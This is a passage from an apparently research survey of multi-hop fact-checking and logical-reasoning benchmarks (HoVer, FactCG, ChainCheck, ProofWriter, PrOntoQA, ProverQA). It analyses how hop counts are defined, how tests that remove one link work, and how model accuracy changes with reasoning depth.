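| Development set | Transformer-XH, 1–2 sentences | Transformer-XH, 3 or more | BERT, 1–2 sentences | BERT, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 76.8% | 66.1% | 72.0% | 66.1% |
| Verdict macro-F1 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
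| Correct verdict and full evidence set | 74.4% | 42.4% | 62.2% | 40.7% |

Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that models do worse when the evidence set is larger. That is clearly true of the last row, but partly because of how the models were scored. A model got credit only if it returned every sentence in the set, and a larger set gives it more chances to miss one.

The evidence about verdicts is much weaker. The percentages imply groups of 82 and 59 examples, so Transformer-XH's 10.7-point drop in accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because a claim with several evidence sets appears several times in the development set. Transformer-XH's macro-F1 barely changed, and BERT's rose.

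Varying the number of layers in Transformer-XH from one to seven didn't show that the claims have a typical number of hops either. Two layers gave the most correct verdicts with full evidence on the development set, and six gave the most on the test set. Ostrowski and colleagues suggested that a model should learn how many hops each claim needs, but the differences between settings look like noise. On the first measure, the best and worst settings differed by only five examples out of 141 on the development set and eight out of 200 on the test set, and each result came from a single training run. On verdict macro-F1, five layers scored best on the development set and worst on the test set.

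Newer results on PolitiFact claims don't separate the claims by number of hops. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models released up to early 2025 on about 6,000 claims with six possible verdicts. Without search or extra reasoning, standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 10 to 30. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised GPT-4o's score to 90, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model could copy it.

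### Counting connected facts with a language model

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) automated hop counting for sentences that language models write about a document. GPT-4o first breaks the document into triples, each containing two entities and a short description of their relationship. It then selects the triples that the sentence relies on. Two triples are connected if they share an entity, and the hop count is the number of triples in the largest connected group.

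They applied this method to RAGTruth, a collection of text by six language models that were describing data, summarising news or answering questions. For comparison, they also counted hops in synthetic claims from MiniCheck's training data:

| Hops | Data descriptions | News summaries | Answers to questions | MiniCheck's synthetic claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
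| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

About half of the model-written claims had at least two hops, compared with 29% of the synthetic ones. Claims with three or more hops made up 16% to 25% of the model-written claims but 6% of the synthetic ones. A checker trained on those synthetic claims would have had few training examples with three or more hops.

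The exact percentages depend on how finely GPT-4o divides the document. Lei and colleagues found it hard to choose a level of detail, because simple triples leave out information and very detailed ones fill the graph with unnecessary links. Some inferences also don't match any triple. For example, a document may say a shop is open on Monday and Tuesday, while the claim says it is open two days a week.

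Lei and colleagues counted hops only in supported claims, because the facts in an unsupported claim may not appear in the document. Their counts therefore can't show whether accuracy changes differently for supported and unsupported claims as the number of hops grows.

### Training on claims with more hops

Lei and colleagues then added multi-hop examples to MiniCheck's training data. They turned 14,646 questions from two multi-hop datasets into claims. They also made 2,068 examples from documents by choosing a chain of three or four triples and having GPT-4o write a claim that mentioned every entity in the chain. To make an unsupported version, GPT-4o removed one link in the chain from the document.

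They trained three small models and tested them on LLM-AggreFact, a set of eleven benchmarks for checking text against documents. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns this into a verdict. Lei and colleagues reported results both with a threshold tuned for each benchmark and with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for their own models:

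| Balanced accuracy | MiniCheck data, tuned | With multi-hop data, tuned | MiniCheck data, not tuned | With multi-hop data, not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

DeBERTa improved with or without tuned thresholds, while the other two models improved only with them. The paper reports that its best model outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 75.9, but it did so only with tuning.

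It is also unclear whether the extra hops caused the gain. Removing both sets of multi-hop examples lowered DeBERTa's tuned score by 3.1 points, but removing either alone lowered it by at most 0.5. Lei and colleagues didn't try adding the same number of single-hop examples, which might have helped as much. They didn't report accuracy by hop count, so the results don't show whether the training helped most on claims with more hops.

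Newer systems score somewhat higher on LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their company's system, which combines three models, scored 79.5, almost the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026. These scores aren't broken down by hop count either.

### Four counts for one claim

Lei and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o include an example in which one sentence describes Scott Derrickson as an American director, screenwriter and producer, and another describes Ed Wood as an American filmmaker, actor, writer, producer and director. Suppose that each sentence opens an article about the man it describes, and that the claim is that both men were American directors and producers.

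Checking this claim requires two articles, two evidence sentences and six triples. Each man accounts for three triples, one for his nationality and two for his occupations, and all six are connected because the men share the same nationality and occupations. But the longest chain of dependent steps has length one, because a checker can look up the two men in either order.

The counts disagree for other claims too. The table includes the claim about the shop from Lei and colleagues' example, a true variant of the claim about the director of *Interstellar*, and the made-up claim about the founder of Acme. The shop's opening days are assumed to be in two sentences of one article, and each fact in the last two claims is assumed to have its own article.

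| Claim | Articles | Evidence sentences | Connected triples | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derrickson and Wood were both American directors and producers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Derrickson and Wood had the same nationality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The shop is open two days a week | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| James Cameron was born in Canada and the director of *Interstellar* in London | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
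| The founder of Acme was born in France | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first claim has twice as many triples as the Acme claim but a third as many dependent steps. In the fourth claim, the triple count leaves out Cameron's birthplace because that fact isn't connected to the other two. The four counts are the same only for the Acme claim, where each fact leads to the next.

The choice of count can greatly change the per-step reliability inferred from a model's score. If a model were 80% accurate on claims like the first one, the guessing formula would give a per-step reliability of 0.60 with one step, 0.77 with two and 0.92 with six. None of these is clearly the right figure. Every fact is a chance to make a mistake, which favours a higher count, but a model that reads Wood's sentence correctly will probably get all three of his facts right. The number of dependent steps also matters because it determines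 how far one mistake can spread.

### What "three-hop accuracy" means

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks, because each of them counts something different:

| Where the count comes from | What counts as one hop | What can add a hop without adding a dependent step |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | a Wikipedia article | another subject that the claim names |
| MMCV | a paragraph, image or table | an independent fact in another item |
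| PolitiHop | a sentence in an evidence set | an explanation spread over more sentences |
| FactCG | a triple in the largest connected group | another fact about the same person |
| Transformer-XH | a layer of the network | a change to the model's design |
| Artificial rule worlds | a rule application in a sequence (proof depth) | nothing |

A three-hop claim could therefore be one sentence that lists a person's nationality and two jobs, or a chain of three deductions. A model could score 95% on the first kind and 75% on the second, so the difference between one benchmark's two-hop score and another's three-hop score does not isolate the effect of adding a hop.

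*DocHop-QA* (2025) lists the hop count and reasoning depth of question-answering benchmarks, defining depth as the average number of sub-questions in a question. The two measures can differ widely. HotpotQA has 2.0 hops and a depth of 1.42, while Loong, a benchmark of long documents, has 10.18 hops and a depth of 3.25. Loong therefore has about five times as many hops as HotpotQA but only 2.3 times the depth.

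One solution is to recount the hops in different benchmarks using a single definition. *VistaHop* (2026) does this for benchmarks of searches that start from an image. A step counts as a hop only if it adds new evidence, so opening a page or repeating a search doesn't count. For benchmarks without hop labels, a language model drafted the shortest chain of evidence sufficient to reach the answer, and people corrected it. Recounting samples of HoVer, MMCV and PolitiHop claims this way would make scores on these benchmarks easier to compare, although annotators would still have to agree on which evidence each claim needs.

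## Tests that remove or falsify one link

Researchers can test whether a model combines the facts needed to verify a claim by removing one of them. The claim's hop count alone doesn't show this. Suppose a model is checking the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, using passages that say Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. If the passage about Mira's birthplace is removed, nothing connects her to Alder, so the correct verdict changes from "supported" to "not enough information". A model that still answers "supported" did not reach that verdict by following the chain through the passages.

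*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) applies the same rule to questions. If an answer depends on two facts, a model that sees only one should usually decline to answer, though another passage may prove the missing fact, as the one on the 1970 World Series did for the claim about the umpire Red Flaherty. False claims are less useful for this test because one contradiction can refute them, and removing a passage that doesn't contain it should then change nothing. With HoVer's two labels, a false claim is "not supported" both before and after the removal, so only true claims can reveal that a model ignores a missing link.

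### Early evidence from two-hop questions

The first doubts concerned HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's claims. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. It still reached an F1 score of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs could answer more than 80% of the questions.

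One question asked for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. The intended route is to learn from the reserve's article that the animal is the bonobo, then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question was about an animal, so a model could choose that paragraph without reading about the reserve. Yang and colleagues' low count of single-article questions was based on what each question logically required, so it could miss questions that a model can answer from one article by guessing from the type of answer.

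Jiang and Bansal's *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) tested question-answering models by adding decoy documents. One question asked what a football organisation had voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer was the world's best goalkeeper. A model could find it by matching the words about the vote, without working out who the father was. The decoy described an invented footballer whom the same organisation had voted best defender that year. The correct answer stayed the same, but matching words now led to two candidates. Strong models scored significantly lower with the decoys added.

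To discourage models from answering without multi-hop inference, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) joins single-hop questions only where one step relies on information from another. It also records which paragraph supports each step, so a chosen link is easy to remove. However, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that models can often still answer the multi-hop questions in benchmarks for search-based systems without genuine multi-hop inference.

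### Removing a fact from HoVer's evidence

A claim includes the answer, which creates a slightly different shortcut. For example, HoVer includes the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis. If the band's article doesn't mention the album, a model given only that article has evidence that the band formed in Indianapolis but not that it made *Telos*. The model might still accept the claim because so many of its words match the article.

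Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested for this by deleting one needed fact from the evidence for HoVer claims. Their models could choose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". One verifier learned the third label from examples in which a fixed placeholder replaced all the evidence. Another learned it from examples with one missing fact. The F1 scores below are for "not enough information" alone, on a scale from 0 to 1:

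| Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Gaps recognised | Gaps called "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Placeholder | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Placeholder | One fact missing | 0.000 | 0% | 43.1% |
| One fact missing | One fact missing | 0.835 | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| One fact missing | Placeholder | 0.973 | 100% | 0% |

The verifier trained on placeholders had learned to recognise the placeholder, not to detect that a fact was missing. When one of the facts supporting the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup was deleted, the verifier gave "supported" a probability of 98.1% and "not enough information" a probability of zero.

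The model labelled the remaining 56.9% of the incomplete cases "refuted". Those verdicts would count as correct under HoVer's merged "not supported" label, so a verifier that never detected missing evidence could have scored 57% on these items.

The verifier trained on missing facts did much better, and its F1 and recall imply that it was right about 93% of the time when it reported a gap. But nobody checked whether the HoVer deletions left the evidence insufficient. If a deleted fact was unnecessary, "supported" was still the right answer. Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 similar examples built from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and 10.8% were not valid cases of insufficient evidence. Errors at that rate would matter for the score of 0.835 but couldn't explain a score of zero. The HoVer results aren't broken down by hop count, and the paper doesn't name the model that produced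 them.

The SciFact experiments suggest that training can cause this failure. With only instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, recognised 96% of 54 human-checked gaps. After training with placeholders, it recognised 1%. Some of its original success came from answering "not enough information" too often. It gave that answer for 45% of the items in the main test sets, but it was the right answer for only 34%.

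Qiu and colleagues tested models on 114 claims, each paired once with sufficient evidence and once with insufficient evidence. A model got credit only if both verdicts were right, so one that always reported a gap or always accepted the claim would score zero. Qwen2.5-7B passed on 54% of the pairs without training, 13% after training with placeholders, and 65% after training on passages that were relevant but insufficient.

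### Edits leave traces

Deleting a passage also shortens the evidence and may reduce its word overlap with the question. A model can learn to detect these changes without following any chain. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such surface cues distinguish complete from broken evidence on MuSiQue. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier ranks the complete evidence for a question above the broken version, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect score. A classifier given only features such as length and word overlap reached 0.922 when the broken version was missing a hop. Similar cues could have contributed to the score of 0.835 on HoVer.

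Replacing a name leaves fewer surface cues. In the Acme example, an editor could change the passage about Mira's birthplace to say that Jonas was born in Alder. The chain breaks because Mira founded Acme, but the evidence still shares the same words with the claim. On MuSiQue, edits like this reduced the surface classifier's AUC to 0.568. A language model may still notice that the new name looks out of place, however, so Han and colleagues added a control in which the name changes everywhere:

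| Version | Founder of Acme | Person born in Alder | Chain | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mira | Mira | intact | no |
| Broken | Mira | Jonas | broken | yes |
| Control | Jonas | Jonas | intact | yes |

A model that follows the chain should rate the control above the broken version. A model that merely detects edits will mark both down.

Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3.8-27B, and it separated original from broken evidence with an AUC of 0.970. But on the pairs where they could build a valid control, the classifier was no better than chance at separating the control from the broken version (0.475). The same language model, asked directly and without extra training, scored lower on the original-versus-broken comparison (0.893), but it responded more strongly to the broken chain than to the edit.

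That advantage was not clear on HotpotQA, where the untrained model's extra sensitivity to the broken chain was too small to distinguish from zero across 2,276 pairs. In another HotpotQA test, a language model rated how probable each passage's text was, one passage at a time. It separated original from broken evidence with an AUC of 0.997, even though it could not compare passages. Even a very high score on a missing-link test can therefore come from detecting unnatural text.

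### Checking passages one at a time

Some systems accidentally remove links because, after a search, they judge each passage separately and discard those that don't seem to support an answer. This works when one passage contains all the evidence, but in a multi-hop chain the evidence is spread across several passages.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The article on the film shows that Shirley Temple played the part but doesn't give the position. Her own article gives it, but doesn't look relevant until the checker knows her name.

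Filtering passages one by one lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024, on 500 HotpotQA questions. The model gave exactly the right answer to 47.0% of the questions when it received all five passages from a search, but to 33.6% after filtering. The filter kept only 46% of the passages needed to answer the questions.

Kumar also ran what amounts to a missing-link test on 200 HotpotQA questions. A small DeBERTa model estimated the probability that two paragraphs together supported a statement containing the correct answer. The average probability was 54% with both needed paragraphs, 13% with one needed and one irrelevant paragraph, and 2.5% with two irrelevant ones. The complete pairs were the shortest, so extra text can't explain their higher average.

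The next experiment asked which passage supports a later hop, using 500 MuSiQue questions with two, three or four hops. DeBERTa scored each passage against a statement built from the original question or from the sub-question for that hop. AUC here is the probability that the right passage ranks above an irrelevant one:

| AUC for finding a later hop's passage | All | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
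| Original question | 0.546 | 0.570 | 0.503 | 0.558 |
| Sub-question written by Qwen2.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.710 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Correct sub-question | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.804 |

DeBERTa was close to chance when given the original question. The correct sub-question raised the same model's AUC to 0.840 on the same passages. For the question about Corliss Archer, the sub-question would be what government position Shirley Temple held. Systems that split HoVer claims similarly replace a description with a name.

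Kumar concludes that hop count stops mattering once the checker has the right sub-question. The scores in the last row barely fall, but the scores with the original question don't fall steadily either, because they start near chance. A different measure, the similarity between the question and the passages needed to answer it, did decline clearly, with its AUC falling from 0.819 at two hops to 0.677 at four.

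The correct sub-questions also contain the answers to earlier hops. When those answers are supplied, a link in a four-hop chain is about as easy to recognise as one in a two-hop chain. This doesn't show that a model could solve a whole four-hop chain as well as a two-hop one, because an early mistake would produce the wrong sub-question.

When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own sub-question from the original question and the top search result, it recovered 31% of the improvement overall and almost none beyond two hops. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a single follow-up question even when two or three steps remained. When the top search result was not one of the needed passages, the sub-questions gave no improvement. Sub-questions written without any search result did slightly worse than the original question.

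### Filling the gap from memory

A missing passage may also have no effect on a model's verdict because the model learned the missing fact in training. If the evidence for the claim about the director of *Interstellar* leaves out Christopher Nolan's birthplace, most language models can supply it from memory. The verdict may be correct, and the model may even have combined the right facts, but the evidence provided doesn't support the claim. FondueQA, a benchmark from November 2026, addresses this problem.

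*ImplicitHop* (2026) gives some idea of how much memory can help. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered questions with their reasoning modes switched off. The prompt contained all the facts they needed, along with 16 decoy chains. When the facts used invented names, all three models scored at least 94% up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two scored at chance. With real names, which let the models use memory as well as the prompt, accuracy at six hops was between 36% and 71%.

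A benchmark about famous people could therefore overstate a model's ability to combine facts. Real names may help in other ways too, such as by making the chains easier to tell apart. These scores are also weak evidence of how the same models would perform with reasoning switched on, which is how people would normally use them for a six-step problem.

*NeoQA* (2025) uses generated news stories about invented events, so a model can't have learned the facts in training and gets little help from memory. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, answered 88% of multi-hop questions correctly when it had sufficient evidence. When the evidence was insufficient and it should have declined to answer, it was right only 25.3% of the time.

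When the bridge entity was missing, 70% to 91% of the errors came from models answering as if the evidence were complete. Most of the models were more likely to get an altered version of a question wrong if they had answered the original correctly with full evidence. This would happen if a model gave the same answer whether or not the chain was intact.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.6% without any evidence on a sample of four-choice multi-hop questions, where guessing would have scored 25%. The events were invented, so the model can't have remembered them and must have used cues in the questions or the choices. A dataset of invented events therefore still needs a test without evidence, just as HoVer needed a claim-only baseline.

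### When one link is false

A test can also make one link in the chain false. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions, each with a false premise. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. Nemati first carried the flag in Rio in 2016. No Iranian won the 125 kg event there, although Hassan Yazdani won gold at 74 kg.

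Yazdani is one of the choices, along with two other real Iranian wrestlers and "I do not know". A model that looks for an Iranian freestyle champion from 2016 will pick him. To detect the problem, it has to identify the right Olympics and then check the weight class.

The models received no evidence, and the right choice was always "I do not know". If a model chose it, Shafiei and colleagues asked whether it lacked the knowledge or thought that the question contained false information. They collected the results in February 2025, so these models are now history:

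| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Then identified a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

Random guessing would choose "I do not know" 25% of the time, so GPT-4o did no better than chance. The last column is probably a share of the "I do not know" answers, not of all questions, although the paper doesn't specify this. Otherwise, GPT-4o and DeepSeek could not score higher in that column than in the one before it. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the false premise in about 11% of all questions, Gemini in 8% and GPT-4o in 6%.

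The format may understate the models' ability. "I do not know" is an odd response to a question one knows is wrong, so a model that detects the error might choose the nearest true answer instead. When Shafiei and colleagues asked four of the models for a written answer and explanation, accuracy was still only 18% to 46%.

Shafiei and colleagues didn't test the same false premises in single-hop questions, so it is also unclear how much the extra hop mattered. A model that accepts a false statement about the 125 kg event might accept it just as readily in a question that names the 2016 Olympics. Comparing the two versions would show whether a false link is harder to notice inside a chain.

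The position of the break could also matter, because a careful model can stop at an impossible first step but has to complete every earlier step before it finds an impossible last one. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) builds questions for search agents in which the break comes at the start, middle or end of the chain, so researchers can compare the three positions.

### What to report beside a hop-graded score

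A high score on four-hop claims is evidence of four-step inference only if the model's verdicts depend on all four links. Researchers can test this by removing one needed link at a time from the complete evidence for true claims and reporting the results separately for each hop count.

Suppose a model accepts 90% of true four-hop claims when the evidence is complete, and still accepts 40% after one link is removed. Removing the link then changed the verdict from "supported" on between 50% and 60% of the claims, so the model relied on that link less often than its original 90% acceptance rate would suggest. If the model had accepted only 5% of the claims with the link missing, the verdict would have changed on between 85% and 90%.

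Requiring a model to detect every removed link would penalise it more on longer claims, because they have more links to remove. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of removals the model detects, which they can also break down by the link's position in the chain.

When a link is removed or falsified, the model might still be reacting to the edit itself or using its memory. The test therefore needs a version with invented names and a control like the one in *ChainCheck*, in which the text changes but the chain stays intact. A claim-only baseline at each hop count would show how often the model can reach the right verdict from the claim's wording alone. People also need to check a sample of the altered items, especially at higher hop counts, where it is harder to tell whether a fact was necessary.

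## True-or-false statements in artificial rule worlds

Researchers can invent a small world of facts and rules and give the model all of it, so the model can't fill gaps from memory and doesn't need to search for evidence. A program can derive everything that follows from the rules, so the true-or-false labels and the number of inference steps are exact.

The world below adapts an example from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020). It has three facts and four rules:

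- Nora is blue, Nora is big, and Omar is young.
- Blue people are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- People who are both big and young are quiet.
- People who are young but not kind are big.

A checker can prove that Nora is quiet in three steps:

| Step | Known so far | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora is blue | Blue people are kind | Nora is kind |
| 2 | Nora is kind | Kind people are young | Nora is young |
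| 3 | Nora is big and young | Big, young people are quiet | Nora is quiet |

The statement has a proof depth of three because its shortest proof applies three rules in succession. Nora's size is a given fact, so looking it up adds nothing to the depth.

Whether Omar is quiet depends on how the benchmark treats unprovable statements. The world's facts and rules do not prove that he is kind. Under a closed-world assumption, anything unprovable is false, so Omar is not kind. The last rule then makes him big, and being big and young makes him quiet. Under an open-world assumption, it is unknown whether he is kind, so it is also unknown whether he is quiet.

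### RuleTaker: accuracy at seen and unseen depths

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated worlds like this to test whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English. For their benchmark, RuleTaker, a program randomly generates up to 16 facts and nine rules, derives every consequence, and discards inconsistent worlds. For each depth, it picks a provable statement and creates a false one by negating a conclusion of that depth. It also picks statements that the world doesn't prove, which are false under the closed-world assumption, and negates half of them to make them true. Templates turn the facts, rules and statements into English.

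Unprovable statements have no proof whose depth can be measured, so Clark and colleagues used the depth at which the attempt to prove them fails.

They trained separate copies of RoBERTa on statements up to different depths and tested each copy on depths zero to five. The scores are now history:

| Depth of test statement | Trained on depth 0 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 | Trained up to depth 5 |
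|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The copy trained on depths up to three did almost as well at depths four and five, which were not in its training data. The copy trained on depths up to two did much worse at every depth it had not been trained on. Within the depths used for training, accuracy stayed nearly flat for all the copies, as it did for BERT after training on HoVer.

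Some scores are far below 50% because most of the deeper test statements are true, and the copy trained on depth zero learned to call a statement false unless it was one of the world's stated facts. A model that called all the deeper statements true would have scored above 50% without applying any rules. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) avoids this imbalance in ProofWriter's open-world data by drawing equal numbers of true, false and unknown statements at each depth.

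Clark and colleagues also ran an early missing-link test on the model trained up to depth five, deleting one sentence at a time from worlds without negation. Deleting a sentence that every proof needed should have changed a correct verdict of "true" to "false", and it did in 81% of cases. The model's accuracy on the original worlds was 99.4%, so ordinary accuracy overstated how closely its verdicts followed the proofs.

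Accuracy again fell steeply with depth when online workers paraphrased the facts and rules. The same copy of the model scored 85.8% at depth zero but 25.4% at depth four. A copy trained on both template sentences and paraphrases scored 99.8% and 90.1% at the same depths. The logic was equally hard for both copies, so most of the first copy's decline came from unfamiliar wording.

### ProofWriter: deriving one step at a time

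Tafjord and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, to write proofs as well as verdicts. They compared two methods. In one, the model writes the verdict and the whole proof at once. In the other, it derives one step at a time:

1. The model reads the world and writes one new fact that follows from a single rule, noting the rule and the facts it used.
2. A program adds the new fact to the world.
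3. The model reads the enlarged world and writes another fact, and the process repeats until the model reports that nothing more follows.
4. The program looks for the statement or its negation among the facts, and assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

In Nora's world, the model might first derive that she is kind. Once that fact is added to the world, the model needs only one rule to show that she is young, and one more to show that she is quiet. It never has to make more than one inference at a time, however deep the proof.

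Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on worlds up to depth three and tested them up to depth five. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a valid one. These are the closed-world results:

| Depth | Correct verdict, all at once | Correct verdict, step by step | Correct proof, all at once | Correct proof, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
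| 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

The all-at-once version was slightly better at writing proofs up to depth three but much worse at greater depths. At depth five, it got 72.9% of verdicts right but only 27.4% of proofs. With open-world labels, the gap was even larger, with 93.7% of verdicts and 35.1% of proofs correct. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed most of the incorrect proofs.

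The accuracy of step-by-step proofs fell more slowly with depth than it would have if errors at each step were independent. If the success rate at depth one, 95.4%, applied to each of five successive steps, 79% of depth-five proofs would be correct. The actual figure was 87.8%, perhaps because the failures were concentrated in certain worlds.

The step-by-step method is slow because it derives every consequence of the world, relevant or not, before looking for the statement. Each step also adds a sentence to the world, and T5 could read only 512 tokens by default. But because the method derives everything, the model doesn't have to select which inferences are worth making, as it would if it wrote a single chain of thought.

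### PrOntoQA: valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) tests models on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of true-or-false problems about invented categories. In a simple example, Alex is a tumpus, tumpuses are wumpuses and wumpuses are opaque, and the model must decide whether the statement "Alex is opaque" is true. Each hop is one rule application, so this example has two hops, while the benchmark's problems have one, three or five.

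In an early version of Saparov and He's dataset, the property in question appeared in only one rule, either with or without "not", so a model could judge a statement by matching its words to that rule and ignoring the categories. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, got almost every verdict right on this version. To block the shortcut, Saparov and He added a rule that gave an unrelated category the opposite property.

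They tested InstructGPT in three kinds of world, with eight worked examples in the prompt and 400 problems for each combination of conditions:

- **Fictional worlds:** the model did well at one and three hops. At five hops, accuracy fell to chance when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order needed for the proof, and only 54.5% of its proofs were valid.
- **False worlds:** these used real categories in random relationships, so a rule might say that all mammals are cats. Accuracy was slightly lower than in fictional worlds.
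- **True worlds:** accuracy was much higher and didn't drop between three hops and five. The model already knew many of the relationships and could skip steps.

Adding a hop therefore didn't necessarily add an inference when the facts were familiar.

PrOntoQA's sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate each line of a chain of thought into logic, then check whether the line follows from what came before and whether it belongs to the correct proof. These checks distinguish inference errors, which are steps that don't follow, from planning errors, which are valid steps that lead away from the goal.

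Suppose the goal is to prove that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous, and the model has worked out that Fae is a carnivore. In this world, carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous. Concluding that Fae is herbivorous would be an inference error. Concluding that Fae is a mammal would be valid but wouldn't help the proof, so it would be a planning error.

In the five-hop fictional worlds, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid under the rules and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first wrong step was usually a planning error. In one case, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot. It correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus, and one of the rules was that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that rule, it kept moving through further categories. When it ran out of categories, it made up a rule, reasoned in a circle, and concluded that Alex was feisty and the statement was true.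 The invented rule was an inference error, but the model had already made a planning error when it skipped the rule about dumpuses.

Saparov and He tried two ways to improve planning, each on 100 five-hop problems. The first was to choose among 40 sampled chains of thought, and the second was to include worked examples of backing out of dead ends. The first produced 56% valid proofs and the second 55%, neither significantly different from the original 54.5%.

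Planning errors make it harder to describe a model with a single per-step reliability. The chance that a model chooses a step that doesn't lead to the answer depends on how many other valid steps are available, so two five-hop problems can differ in difficulty even if every correct step is equally easy.

### ProverQA: harder problems and unnecessary steps

PrOntoQA soon became too easy. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, report that GPT-4o solved every PrOntoQA problem in their test when it wrote a chain of thought.

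In their own benchmark, ProverQA, a program works backwards from the statement. It chooses a rule that could establish the statement, uses a theorem prover to work out whether each of the rule's conditions must be true or false, and then does the same for those conditions. A language model turns the logic into a short story. There are 1,500 problems, and the verdict can be true, false or uncertain. These scores are also history:

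| Accuracy with chain of thought | 1–2 steps | 3–5 steps | 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 95.2% | 83.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 94.2% | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, no irrelevant sentences, premises in order | 95.6% | 87.4% | 62.4% |

Removing irrelevant sentences and putting the premises in order reduced the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 44 points to 33. The longest problems also require working backwards from a false conclusion to a false condition more often, so extra steps may not explain all of the remaining drop.

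The step counts can also be too high. Suppose Nora's world included the rule that big people are quiet. The three-step proof would still be valid, but a model could reach the verdict in one step. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, checked several datasets for unnecessary steps. In ProverQA, 8% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones could be solved with fewer premises than the stated proof uses. Some models may therefore have failed on problems that needed fewer steps than the labels suggest.

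ProofWriter's depth labels are more accurate. The shortest proofs of its depth-five statements have 5.05 rule applications on average, and 4.74 of those appear in every possible proof.

### Reasoning models decline later

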